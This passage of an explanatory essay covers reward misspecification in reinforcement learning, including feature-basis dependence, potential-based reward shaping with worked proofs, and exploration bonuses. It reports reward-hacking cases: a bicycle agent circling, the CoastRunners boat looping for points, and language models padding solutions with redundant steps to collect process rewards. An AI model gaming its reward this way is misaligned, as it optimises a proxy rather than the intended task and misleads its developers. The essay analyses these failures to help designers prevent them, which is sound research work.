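Suppose one source gives $f_1$ as the reward and the other gives $f_2$. Taking each weight from either source produces four candidates: $f_1$, $f_2$, $f_1+f_2$ and zero. In the new features, these rewards are $0.5u+0.5v$ and $0.5u-0.5v$. They have the same weight on $u$, so picking weights produces only the two original rewards. The sum $f_1+f_2$, which may well be the right answer, is no longer a candidate.

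MIRD-IF, the variant of MIRD that picks weights this way, therefore needs a good choice of features. Plain MIRD mixes the behaviour that the two rewards produce, and that behaviour does not change when we rewrite the rewards using different features.

Liu and colleagues' Linear Max-Min method also depends on the choice of features. It guards against the worst reward with non-negative weights, but to simplify the calculation it first recombines the features so that they no longer overlap statistically under the base policy. It then requires non-negative weights on the recombined features, which changes the set of rewards it allows. In the traffic example, the reward $f_2$ has no negative weight in the original features but has a weight of −0.5 on $v$ in the recombined ones, so an adversary restricted to non-negative weights could use it only with the original features.

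### Weather, emeralds and ducklings

Philosophers of science met the same difficulty when they tried to say how close a false theory is to the truth. In the 1970s, David Miller objected to the natural method of counting the theory's errors, because the count depends on the language used to state the theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains his objection with a weather example.

Suppose the weather is hot, rainy and windy. We can describe it with those three words, or keep "hot" and define two new ones. Weather is *Minnesotan* if it is both hot and rainy, or neither, and *Arizonan* if it is both hot and windy, or neither. With either vocabulary, we can describe the same eight kinds of weather.

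| Forecast | Errors about hot, rainy, windy | Errors about hot, Minnesotan, Arizonan |
|---|---|---|
| Cold, rainy, windy | 1 | 3 |
| Cold, dry, windy | 2 | 2 |
| Cold, dry, still | 3 | 1 |

The best forecast in one language is the worst in the other. A speaker of the new language could define "rainy" as "hot if and only if Minnesotan", so the old words can look just as artificial as the new ones. The original features can likewise be defined from the new ones, since $f_1$ is half the sum of $u$ and $v$.

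Miller (1975), in *The accuracy of predictions*, made the argument about numerical quantities, and Fitelson (2011), in *Accuracy, Language Dependence and Joyce's Argument for Probabilism*, gives a worked example. Two quantities $x$ and $y$ have true values 0 and 1. One theory predicts 0.15 and 1.225, and a second predicts 0.1 and 1, which is closer on both. If we describe the same situation with $y-2x$ and $2y-3x$, whose true values are 1 and 2, the first theory predicts 0.925 and 2, the second predicts 0.8 and 1.7, and the first is now closer on both.

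This case also applies to rewards, because weights also change by a linear formula when we change the features. If we read the numbers as weights, there is no general answer to which of two proxies has more accurate weights.

In Nelson Goodman's puzzle about prediction, an object is *grue* if it is green and examined before a certain future date, or blue and not examined before then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the evidence fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, but the two disagree about emeralds not examined before that date. A measure that counts speed only on highways is built like "grue", because it agrees with a measure that counts speed everywhere as long as all the tests are on highways.

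Satosi Watanabe's *ugly duckling theorem* is about similarity. A duckling and two swans can form eight possible groups, including the empty one. If each group counts as a property that its members share, any two of the birds share exactly two properties, so the duckling is as similar to each swan as the swans are to each other. We can call the swans more alike only if we treat some properties as more important than others. Watanabe's *Epistemological Relativity* (1986) presents a general theorem that covers both grue and the duckling.

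### Reasons to prefer some features

Some philosophers reply that certain properties are more natural than others. On this view, "hot" and "rainy" pick out real divisions in the world and "Minnesotan" does not. David Armstrong held that mature science tells us which properties are genuine. A critic can answer that we don't yet know which ones those are, so we could not estimate how close any theory is to the truth. Defenders can look for evidence that a property is genuine, such as whether it enters into causal relations.

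This reply helps less with rewards, because designers have good reason to care about features such as commute time and political cost, which are unlikely to appear in fundamental physics.

Another reply is that the two languages do not express the same thing. Changing only "hot" to "cold" in the original language changes all three descriptions in the new one, so possibilities that are neighbours in one language are far apart in the other. If a possibility's neighbours are part of what it is, the two languages describe different possibilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this reply as unsatisfying on its own, because researchers who use different concepts could then no longer compare their theories. The reply does not work for rewards, because the two formulas give the same number in every state, and a system trained on either receives the same signal.

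One could also restrict which translations are allowed. Fitelson extended Miller's argument to degrees of belief, which required a nonlinear translation in the case he examined. *What Language Dependence Problem?* (2022) replies that there is no real problem, because Fitelson's argument assumes that nonlinear translations are valid. But the feature changes in the traffic example are linear, so any theory that treats rewards as weighted sums has to allow them.

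A more practical test is whether people can measure or change the features separately. If one sensor covers the highways and another the local streets, either can fail while the other still works, so it makes sense to think of errors in $f_1$ and $f_2$ instead of $u$ and $v$.

Changing variables separately can also reveal the features behind raw data. *Space as an Interventional Invariant* (2026) reports that earlier work on causal models showed that interventions can identify hidden variables up to their order and a separate rescaling of each. Mixtures such as $u$ and $v$ are then no longer equally good descriptions. But which variables are identified depends on the available interventions. An extra highway lane may improve $f_1$ alone, while a policy that shifts congestion one for one from highways to local streets changes $v$ but not $u$.

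The designers' own list of aims is probably the best guide for sorting errors. Pan and colleagues define the types of error in terms of desiderata, and political cost is one of the desiderata they list for COVID. A proxy without political cost therefore leaves out an aim, however we write the formula. This label is useful because designers can learn from it that one of their aims has no term in the reward.

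The drawback is that the type of error depends on both the proxy and the list of aims. A team whose only stated aim is total traffic flow will classify the highway proxy differently from a team that lists highways and local streets separately. To compare how often each type leads to failure across studies, researchers would need to write their lists of aims by a common rule.

### Features inside learned reward models

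Many learned reward models have no list of aims. A neural network turns a question and an answer into a set of numbers, and a final linear layer weights and adds them. These numbers are the model's features, which nobody chose. In *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025), everyone shares the same features, but each person has their own weights. People only rank pairs of answers, without having to explain their criteria.

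*Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) and the method that *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (2026) builds on have the same structure. In the latter, a matrix $V$ holds reward directions that all users share, and $w$ holds one user's weights. If $\Delta$ is the difference between the network's representations of two answers, the model predicts that the user prefers the first with probability

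$$\sigma(\Delta^{\mathsf T}Vw),$$

where $\sigma$ is a function that turns any number into a probability. For any invertible matrix $M$, replacing $V$ with $VM$ and $w$ with $M^{-1}w$ gives the same predictions. It is therefore risky to read a large weight as a sign that the user cares about some particular thing, since an equally accurate version of the model might have no such weight.

Developers can choose a basis by convention. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) describes a method that uses principal component analysis to find perpendicular directions along which the differences between preferred and rejected answers vary most. The survey reports that these directions are easy to interpret and that the first matches the majority's preference. But the directions depend on the comparisons in the data, and people's aims need not be perpendicular.

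*FaST* (2025) avoids the problem by giving each feature its own fixed scorer and learning only a user's weights. Because the features are fixed, a wrong weight has a clear meaning.

Research on *disentanglement* aims to make a network recover the separate factors behind its data. *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (2026) restates a 2019 result that this is impossible from unlabelled data alone, because infinitely many sets of factors fit the data equally well. Extra assumptions can help, and the paper studies one that restricts how the factors may combine. Labels also make the task easier. *Information Routing in Atomistic Foundation Models* (2026) tested how well models of atoms and molecules separate two known factors, chemical composition and geometry. The separation depended more on what the models had learned to predict than on how their networks were built.

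For reward models, this suggests that developers who want features with clear meanings should supply labels or edited answers, as Crome does when it changes one attribute of an answer at a time. They can also apply the span criterion without interpreting any feature, by freezing the network, scoring some answers carefully, and refitting only the last layer. If the model then scores new answers correctly, the weights were wrong. If it still makes mistakes, its features may lack something important, although having too few scored answers could also cause the mistakes.

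### A test with missing features

In *Reward-Estimated Hypergradient for Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Black-Box Follower* (November 2026), Kusaka, Kudo and colleagues tested what happens when a learned reward lacks features. In their setting, one agent (the leader) shapes the environment in which another (the follower) pursues its own reward. The leader sees only the follower's behaviour, so it has to infer the follower's reward to predict how the follower will respond to changes.

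Their method assumes that the follower's reward is a weighted sum of known features. They prove that, under this assumption, watching the follower in sufficiently varied environments reveals its reward up to an added constant. They note that the assumption is harmless in discrete environments, where one feature per state can express any reward, but not in continuous ones.

The continuous test was a simulated building with eight zones. The leader set the insulation and airflow, and the follower ran the heating and cooling. The follower's reward normally penalised the square of each zone's temperature error. In a condition called "basis mismatch", it also included products of two zones' errors, while the learned reward could use only squares. No weighting of the squares produces such a product, so the true reward lay outside the span of the learned reward's features, which is a more serious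 fault than a change of basis.

| Condition | Leader's return (closer to zero is better) |
|---|---|
| Correct features | −129.6 |
| Missing features (products) | −128.4 to −129.5 |
| Three weights fixed at wrong values | −129.9 |
| Two irrelevant features added | −131.8 |
| Five irrelevant features added | −130.9 |
| Three largest weights fixed at their true values | −141.4 |
| Leader ignores how the follower will respond | −153.2 |

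Missing features, wrong weights and irrelevant features all made little difference to the leader. The three wrong weights were on the features that the follower's behaviour revealed least about, and the method already reduces the influence of such features.

But the leader's return is a poor guide to whether the learned reward was right. Fixing three weights at their true values lowered the return more than any of the errors did. In the basis-mismatch condition, a leader that was given the follower's exact reward scored between −171.4 and −155.8 because its training became unstable. Kusaka and colleagues attribute their method's better result to the way it smooths the learned reward. The experiment therefore shows that a leader can do well in this building without the right features, but it doesn't show that the leader recovered the follower's true reward.

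## Shaping errors and positive reward cycles

Some proxies contain the whole true reward but fail because of what designers added to it. Designers usually do this because the true reward is *sparse*, meaning it is zero except at the end of a successful run. Failed runs all have the same return, so the agent learns nothing from them, and it may need very many attempts before it first succeeds by chance.

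Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, trained agents to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal on a grid. Agents given only the final reward succeeded in 2.3% of runs. Adding rewards for progress, known as *reward shaping*, raised this to 97.6%. A language model wrote these extra rewards and revised them after short trials. But on a smaller grid, where agents succeeded 99.8% of the time without shaping, a shaping reward that the language model wrote in one attempt lowered the success rate to 85.3%.

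A *shaping error* occurs when the added reward changes which policies are best. It often creates a *positive reward cycle*, a loop of states that the agent can repeat to collect added reward without making progress.

### The bicycle and the boat

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, wanted an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, according to their account as quoted by Klassen (2016) in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, they rewarded the agent for driving towards the goal and did not punish it for driving away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point. It earned reward on the part of each circle that headed towards the goal and received no penalty on the rest.

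Klassen reduces the problem to a few states in a row. Each step gives a reward of $-1$, reaching the goal gives $100$, and there is no discounting. If designers add $3$ for each step in the right direction, a step forward and a step back together give $2-1=1$, so repeating the pair enough times gives more reward than reaching the goal. If they also subtract $3$ for each step back, the pair gives $2-4=-2$, the same as without any shaping.

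OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a loop in CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. Most people think the aim is to finish the race quickly, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route. OpenAI's agent found a lagoon where it could circle and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way round the course, but the agent scored on average 20% higher than human players.

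### Two steps from the goal

Suppose an agent starts two steps from a goal worth 10, with $\gamma = 0.99$. It can move closer, move back or stay where it is, and the run ends at the goal. The designers add 1 for each step closer and do not penalise retreat. Finishing at once is worth

$$1 + 0.99\,(1+10) \approx 11.9,$$

while stepping forward and back forever is worth

$$1 + 0.99^2 + 0.99^4 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-0.99^2} \approx 50.3 .$$

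The goal would have to be worth about 48.7 before finishing became the better choice. With a discount factor of $\gamma=0.9$, the loop would be worth only 5.3 and finishing 10.9, so the same bonus would do no harm.

Subtracting 1 for each step back removes most of the problem. An endless loop is then worth only 0.5, and finishing is again the best policy.

### The theorem and its proof

The exact form of this remedy is potential-based shaping, which adds $\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$ to the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$, where $\Phi$ is some potential function of the state. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* that this leaves the optimal policies unchanged. We can see why by adding up the shaping rewards along a run of $T$ steps.

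1. The discounted total is
$$\big(\gamma\Phi(s_1)-\Phi(s_0)\big)+\gamma\big(\gamma\Phi(s_2)-\Phi(s_1)\big)+\dots+\gamma^{T-1}\big(\gamma\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_{T-1})\big).$$
2. Every potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. These cancel, leaving $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0)$.
3. The first of these terms vanishes if the run ends in a state with zero potential. It also vanishes if the run never ends and the potential is bounded, because $\gamma^T$ shrinks towards zero.
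4. The total is then $-\Phi(s_0)$, which depends only on the starting state. Every policy's value changes by the same amount, so the ranking of policies stays the same.

The last step covers all policies, so near-optimal ones also stay near-optimal, as Klassen notes.

In the example, suppose the potential is minus the distance to the goal. The first step forward now earns $0.99\times(-1)+2=1.01$, and the step into the goal earns 1 in addition to the goal's reward of 10. A step back to the start earns $-0.98$.

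| Behaviour | True reward alone | With +1 per step closer | With the potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finish at once | 9.9 | 11.9 | 11.9 |
| Step forward and back forever | 0 | 50.3 | 2.0 |
| Stay at the start forever | 0 | 0 | 2.0 |

The potential adds 2.0 to each row, so only the goal reward separates them.

A cycle can earn reward under potential-based shaping, although people often conclude that it earns nothing. With $\gamma=0.99$, a step from a state with potential $-2$ to one with potential $-1$ and back earns $1.01-0.99\times0.98\approx0.04$. Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, give the general formula: a loop of $L$ steps that starts and ends in $s_0$ earns $(\gamma^L-1)\Phi(s_0)$. This is positive when $\Phi(s_0)$ is negative, and zero for every loop only when $\gamma=1$. The agent still gains nothing overall, because the loop delays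 the 2.0 of shaping reward ahead of it by two steps. The delay reduces the present value of that reward to 1.96, which cancels the 0.04.

### What necessity means

The theorem has a second half, which is easy to overstate. Zou, Ren and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Shaping via Meta-Learning*, describe the potential-based form as both necessary and sufficient for preserving the optimal policy. Ng and colleagues add a qualification: other changes may lead to suboptimal policies "unless further assumptions are made about the underlying MDP". (MDP stands for Markov decision process.)

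In the simplest case, two actions lead to the same next state, and the added reward is 1 higher for the first action than for the second. If the second is truly better by 0.5, the agent will choose wrongly. If the second is truly better by 2, or if the first was better anyway, the added reward does no harm. So for any added reward that is not potential-based, there is some environment in which it leads the agent to choose wrongly, but the designers may not be using that environment.

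Designers who know their environment well enough can therefore use other bonuses safely. In the two-step example, they could keep the original bonus if the goal were worth 60. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* extends the 1999 result by identifying all the changes that preserve the optimal policies of one task.

### Rewarding a value or a change in value

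Ng and colleagues recommended using the optimal value function, $V^*$, which gives the value of each state under the best possible policy, as a potential. In the example, $V^*$ is 9.9 at the start and 10 one step from the goal. With $\Phi=V^*$, both correct steps have a total reward of 0, staying at the start has a reward of −0.10, and stepping back has a reward of −0.20. Zou and colleagues show that this pattern is general: on average, the best actions in each state earn zero and all others earn less. The agent can therefore recognise a mistake from the next reward, without waiting for the run to end.

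Now suppose the designers add the value itself as a reward each time the agent arrives in a state. An agent that takes one step forward and stays there collects 10 at every step, for a total of 1,000, while finishing earns only 19.9. The designers have conflated reward with value, as in Marklund and colleagues' example of the agent that stops at the means.

### Where the guarantee stops

The proof requires a potential of zero in every state that ends the run. Suppose the two-step world also has an exit next to the start, worth nothing, and the designers give it a potential of 12. An agent that leaves through the exit keeps $0.99\times12$ from that potential and scores 13.9 in total, more than the 11.9 for reaching the goal.

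The same requirement applies to adding a constant to every reward, a change that looks even safer. In a task that never ends, this is a special case of potential-based shaping. Müller and Kudenko (2025) point out in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that it can change the optimal policy in a task that does end, because the matching potential is not zero in the final state. If the designers in our example added 0.2 to the reward at every step, staying at the start forever would earn 20 and finishing would earn 10.3.

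Time limits cause a related problem. Developers often cut off a training run after a fixed number of steps, and the agent then keeps $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)$ for the state it is in. Müller and Kudenko set the potential to zero there too. Khabibullaev and Dandekar did not, and accepted a small error. Their limit was 324 steps with $\gamma=0.99$, so $\gamma^T$ was about 0.04. With a limit of 10 steps, it would have been 0.90, and the error could have mattered.

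Designers sometimes want to give advice about actions, such as "turn left here", which a potential over states cannot express. They could use a potential $\Phi(s,a)$ that also depends on the action. The shaping rewards still cancel when summed, except for $-\Phi(s_0,a_0)$, which depends on the agent's first action. If the advised action has a potential of 3 and the alternative has 0, the advised action looks worse by 3. The agent has to add the potential back when it compares actions, or the advice will have the opposite effect.

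The original theorem also assumes a fixed potential. Müller and Kudenko (2026), in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, cite later work extending the guarantee to potentials that change during training. But agents often learn from stored experience, whose shaping rewards may come from an outdated potential, so Müller and Kudenko recalculate the stored rewards after each update. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, examines when the guarantees still hold with stored experience, learned value estimates and reward normalisation.

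### Learning speed in the navigation study

The theorem concerns which policies are best, but a training run may never find them. Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, showed that for several algorithms, shaping with a potential produces the same updates as using that potential as the agent's initial Q-values. Shaping therefore works like a first guess, and its effect on learning depends on how good the guess is and how the algorithm uses it.

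Even a perfect potential can fail to help. Müller and Kudenko used $V^*$ as the potential in a 25-by-25 grid and varied the agent's initial estimates. With initial estimates of 0, the agent learned quickly but took much longer to become reliable. With estimates of 1 or −1, it had not settled on a good policy after 100,000 steps.

Khabibullaev and Dandekar compared several forms of guidance in pre-registered experiments. Their agent had to cross a nine-by-nine grid through the single opening in a line of wall or lava, and it could see only a small square of the map around itself. They tried two potentials, one based on the straight-line distance to the goal and one on the length of the shortest open path. They also tried a bonus for reducing the straight-line distance, with no penalty for moving away. Each entry in the table is the success rate averaged over all of training and ten runs.

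| Guidance | Lava, 7×7 view | Lava, 5×5 view | Wall, 7×7 view | Wall, 5×5 view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| Straight-line potential | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| Shortest-path potential | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.88 | 0.65 |
| Straight-line bonus | 0.00 | not tested | 0.00 | not tested |

None of the 20 agents trained with the bonus learned the task. Moving back and forth between two neighbouring squares takes six actions, including turns, and repeating this forever earns a return of about 2.0, roughly as much as reaching the goal. The agents in the second row were trained with the same distances in potential-based form, and most of them learned the task.

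The two potentials have the same guarantee but gave very different results on the lava map, where agents without guidance failed mainly because they could not find the opening. The shortest-path potential leads agents through it, while the straight-line potential can lead them up to the lava beside it. On the wall map with the larger view, agents already learned well without guidance, so neither potential could help much.

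The straight-line potential also increased deaths in lava early in training. Lava ends the run, so its potential must be zero, and stepping into it cancels the agent's negative potential all at once. Halfway along the route, this gives a shaping reward of 0.5, compared with about 0.12 for the best step towards the goal. Over a whole run, the shaping total is the same whether the agent dies or succeeds, so dying is never optimal, but an untrained agent hasn't yet learned this. With the larger view, 53% of runs in the first 500,000 steps ended in lava, compared with 23% without shaping. With the smaller view, the figures were 58% and 19%.

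Agents also looped under potential-based shaping. On the wall map with the smaller view, three of the ten agents with the shortest-path potential never learned and went in circles until time ran out. Without discounting, their failed runs collected more reward than runs that reached the goal, about 2.6 versus 2.1, because the small gains from each cycle add up. Khabibullaev and Dandekar suspected this was the cause and shifted the potential so that lingering reduced the reward. Two of ten new agents still never learned. The cause remains unknown, and with so few runs the failure rates are only rough estimates.

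### Step rewards in language models

When a language model solves a mathematics problem step by step, developers can reward each good step as well as the right answer, using a *process reward model*, a second network that scores partial solutions. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, found that adding these scores could give worse training results than rewarding the answer alone. The models learned to repeat steps that were correct but unnecessary.

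Suppose each correct step scores 0.9 and a correct answer scores 1. A correct solution in five steps earns 5.5. A solution with ten more steps that restate the obvious earns 13.5 from its steps alone, even if its answer is wrong. The model never returns to the same state, since its text keeps growing, but the incentive is the same as in the bicycle example.

Gao and colleagues proposed two corrections, both of which limit the total reward a solution can collect. *Clipping* caps the step scores so that an extra good step adds nothing. *Delta* rewards each step with the difference between neighbouring steps' scores, and these differences largely cancel along the solution. *Stop Summation* (Cheng and colleagues, 2025) instead changes how the scores combine. It sets the value of a step to the lowest score among the steps to come, rather than the sum used in ordinary reinforcement learning. Another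 good step cannot raise that minimum, so padding a solution does not increase its value.

Müller and Kudenko's 2026 method for robots uses a learned score as a potential. A small vision-language model judges which of two images is closer to a stated goal, and a second network learns the score from these judgements. An earlier method used such a score as the reward itself, so errors in the judgements could change what the robot learned to do. When the score serves as a potential, errors can slow learning but do not change the best policy. Müller and Kudenko keep the potential below 0.9 and set the goal reward to 1, so that the final step into the goal always earns some reward.

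Developers of reasoning models could treat step scores in the same way. They would reward each step by how much it changes the score of the partial solution, and set the score to zero at the end. Without discounting, the step rewards would then add up to the same total for every solution to a given problem. A sound argument would therefore receive no more reward than a lucky guess with the same answer. Developers who value good reasoning for its own sake need step scores to affect how solutions are ranked, so they cannot use this method.

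Language models also create cycles when they write rewards for other agents. Wang and colleagues found that "reward flooding", in which the agent accumulates shaping reward without completing the task, was one of the two most common faults in such rewards. Their automatic check flags a high average reward combined with a success rate below 20%, and the language model then revises its code. Much of the improvement came from telling the model about common faults, whether or not the check had detected one. In a stricter comparison, where the model also received this advice before its first attempt, revision had no statistically reliable benefit.

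### A fourth type of error?

A shaping error is an ontological error if we classify it by its formula, because the bonus for moving closer is a feature of the proxy that has no weight in the true reward. In a particular environment, it can also look like a misweighting. Cutting the bonus in the two-step example from 1 to 0.2 makes finishing the best policy again, so the designers could say that only the weights were wrong.

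Shaping errors differ from other misspecifications in that designers can repair them without learning more about the goal, because the proxy already contains the true reward. To repair the distance bonus, designers only have to rewrite it as a change in potential, and the proof holds for any true reward. Repairing the COVID proxy requires someone to notice that political cost matters and find a way to measure it.

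The boat race, often given as an example of a shaping error, is better classed as an ontological error that produced a positive reward cycle. DeepMind (2020) describes the points for hitting targets as a shaping reward that changed the optimal policy, and notes that shaping rewards can do this when they are not potential-based. But in OpenAI's account, the game's score was the whole reward, with no separate reward for finishing for the points to supplement. Turning the score into a potential would have removed the incentive to circle in the lagoon, but also the incentive to do anything else, because every route would have had the same total. The designers would first have needed to add a reward for finishing.

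Shaping errors can also occur without a cycle, so a designer who checks only for cycles would miss them. Wang and colleagues point out that a bonus the agent can collect only once cannot accumulate, but can still change which course of action it prefers. Suppose the agent two steps from the goal can also fetch a useless key five steps away for a single bonus of 3, which adds ten steps. The detour raises the reward it earns from 9.9 to 11.8 but lowers the true value from 9.9 to 9.0.

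## Exploration bonuses that shaping guarantees do not cover

A potential helps an agent only if the designers have some idea which states represent progress. When they don't, they often reward the agent for exploring. Researchers call this reward *intrinsic motivation* because the agent calculates it from its own experience. The agent trains on the sum of this reward and the task reward, which researchers call *extrinsic*.

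An exploration bonus can determine whether an agent learns a task. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) placed agents in a simulated nine-room maze with a reward of 1 in the room farthest from the start. Agents trained on that reward alone never found it, while agents that also received a curiosity bonus usually learned to reach it every time. But as *Intrinsically-Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out, intrinsic rewards need not be potential-based, so they may change which policy is best.

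### Two kinds of bonus

A *visit-count bonus* pays the agent for entering states it has seldom entered before. Forbes, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation*, use

$$F_t = \frac{\alpha}{n(s_t)},$$

where $n(s_t)$ is the number of visits to the state so far in the current episode (one run from start to finish) and $\alpha$ sets the size of the bonus. The first visit pays $\alpha$, the second $\alpha/2$, and so on.

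A *prediction-error bonus* pays the agent for being surprised. The agent trains a model $f$ to predict what it will observe after each action, and its bonus is the squared error

$$F_t = \lVert f(x_t,a_t) - \phi(x_{t+1}) \rVert^2 ,$$

where $x_t$ is the current observation and $\phi$ reduces an observation, usually an image, to a shorter list of features. Large errors tend to occur in places the agent hardly knows.

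The classical shaping theorem requires a fixed potential that depends only on the state. Any such potential gives the same reward each time the agent moves from one room to another, whereas the visit-count bonus gives less the second time. The prediction-error bonus also changes from one episode to the next, as the model improves. The theorem holds because the total shaping reward depends only on where the agent starts. Adding visit counts to the state would make the visit-count bonus a fixed function, but its total would still depend on the agent's route.

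### The noisy television

*How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) traces the best-known failure of curiosity to Schmidhuber's 1991 work. The original version of curiosity used prediction errors directly as rewards. In a random environment these errors never go away, so an agent can keep earning reward by watching something unpredictable, such as television static. The first proposed solution was to reward only errors that shrink over time.

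Burda and colleagues explain the attraction with a variant of the bonus, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to what happened. Even with a perfect model, the expected bonus equals the entropy of the next observation, a measure of its randomness. A television that shows one of eight channels at random has an entropy of $\ln 8 \approx 2.08$ per step. With $\gamma=0.99$ and a bonus weight of 0.01, watching forever yields a discounted bonus of 2.08, about twice a single goal reward of 1.

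Burda and colleagues had not seen this problem in their experiments on games, so they built a test for it. They put a television in the nine-room maze and gave the agent an action that changed the channel at random. This slowed learning drastically, although some agents reached the goal consistently after enough training.

One of the two bonuses tested should in principle ignore some kinds of noise. It learns its features by predicting the agent's action from the observations before and after it, so it tends to keep only what the agent can influence. This failed with the remote control, because the agent's own action then caused the noise. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* reports that visit counts reliably avoided noisy televisions in small grid worlds. Counting is not feasible when there are very many states, and visit counts would also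 fail if the television had an endless supply of new images.

### Bonuses that fade and bonuses that persist

A count-based bonus fades if visits are counted throughout training, since the thousandth visit to a state adds only $\alpha/1000$ to the reward. A prediction-error bonus also fades if the environment is predictable and the model can learn it. As the bonus shrinks, the best policy for the combined reward approaches the best policy for the true reward. The final policy can still be biased if training ends too early, or if the agent has stopped trying alternatives by the time the bonus is gone.

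An exploration bonus persists throughout training if it is based on visit counts that reset each episode, or on prediction error when the agent observes static. A persistent bonus biases the final policy whenever the bonus for a detour exceeds the reward lost to the delay. Suppose an agent is one step from a goal with reward 1. With $\gamma=0.995$, arriving a step later reduces the discounted reward by 0.005. If $\alpha=0.02$, a detour through a new state earns a bonus of 0.02, and even a third visit to a state earns 0.007, so the agent should wander before finishing. With $\gamma=0.99$ and $\alpha=0.005$, the delay reduces the reward by 0.01 and a new state earns only 0.005, so the bonus does no harm here.

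Designers can therefore reduce $\alpha$ until the wandering stops. Forbes and colleagues object that a smaller $\alpha$ may also weaken the exploration the bonus was meant to produce, and does not generally guarantee the right policy.

### Advice that fades to zero

*Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues, 2020) studied extra rewards from an outside adviser, such as 1 point for each move right or down in a grid whose goal is in the bottom right corner. It started from *dynamic potential-based advice*, a 2015 method that was meant to make any such reward harmless. The method learns a potential $\Phi(s,a)$ from the advice during training and adds the changes in that potential to the reward. Its inventors argued that the optimal policy would stay the same as long as the potential started at zero.

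The proof contained a mistake. Shaping of this kind lowers the agent's estimate of each action's value by the potential of that action. The 2015 argument subtracted the initial potential, which is zero, but the correct amount at time $t$ is the current potential:

$$Q_{\text{shaped}}(s,a) = Q_{\text{true}}(s,a) - \Phi_t(s,a).$$

The guarantee therefore holds only for the agent's first action. Behboudian and colleagues confirmed this in a grid of four squares, where an adviser rewarded every move away from the goal. The agent failed to converge to the best policy, even with more random exploration.

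Adding the current potential back to the agent's estimates fixed the policy, but with a good adviser, the corrected agent learned more slowly than an agent with no advice. This happens because good advice makes the potential more and more negative in this method, so adding back the latest value discourages the advised action more than the earlier shaping had encouraged it.

Their alternative, *policy-invariant explicit shaping* (PIES), leaves the true reward alone. The agent learns one value function $Q$ from the true reward and another, $A$, from the advice, and picks the action with the highest

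$$Q(s,a) + \xi A(s,a).$$

The weight $\xi$ starts at 1 and falls by $1/C$ after each episode until it reaches zero. From then on the advice has no effect, so the agent can converge to the best policy however bad the adviser was. Good advice sped up learning in a 20-by-20 grid and in balancing a pole on a cart.

Designers still have to choose $C$, which sets how fast the advice fades. In the four-square grid, Behboudian and colleagues used $C=5$ for the bad adviser and $C=50$ for the good one. Designers can't tune $C$ to the quality of the advice if they don't know how good it is. The guarantee is also of little use if the agent still needs the advice when it runs out.

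### Paying the bonus and taking it back

Forbes, Gupta and colleagues keep the bonus throughout training. Their method, *potential-based intrinsic motivation* (PBIM), pays it as usual until the last step of each episode and then subtracts everything the agent has collected. If the episode has $N$ steps, numbered from 0, the shaping reward on the last step is

$$F'_{N-1} = -\sum_{n=0}^{N-2} \frac{F_n}{\gamma^{\,N-1-n}} .$$

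The division compensates for discounting. With $\gamma=0.9$, a bonus of 1 on the first step of a three-step episode requires subtracting $1/0.81\approx1.23$ on the last step, an amount whose discounted value at the first step is 1.

The best policy stays the same because, at any step, the final deduction will cancel any bonus the agent earns from then on. The deduction also covers bonuses the agent has already collected, but its later actions can't change that amount. The bonuses therefore give it no reason to prefer one action over another. This argument requires that episodes end and that each bonus depend only on what the agent has done so far. The second condition excludes *empowerment*, a bonus for being in states where the agent's future actions have a large influence.

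A run of small rewards followed by a large penalty can teach an untrained agent that places near the end of an episode are bad, which is a problem if the goal is there. A normalised version of the method therefore subtracts the average bonus from each step, so that the bonuses and the final adjustment that offsets them both average zero.

Forbes and colleagues tested both versions in a grid where the agent has to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. They tried three sizes of visit-count bonus, with $\alpha$ set to 0.005, 0.02 and 0.025. The discount factor was 0.99 for the smallest bonus and 0.995 for the other two. Each entry gives the number of training steps, in millions, before the agent reached its final performance, and then the average length of its episodes.

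| Training reward | Smallest bonus | Middle bonus | Largest bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bonus | 2.95; 35.9 | Never learned | Never learned |
| Plain bonus | 1.46; 37.3 | 2.88; 60.5 | 6.07; 62.0 |
| Bonus with repayment | 2.29; 37.1 | Never learned | Never learned |
| Normalised, with repayment | 1.67; 36.4 | 1.67; 51.8 | 1.26; 51.2 |

With the two larger bonuses, agents trained on the plain bonus took about ten more steps per episode than those trained with normalised repayment, as we would expect if they wandered. With the smallest bonus, there was little bias to remove, and repayment slightly delayed learning.

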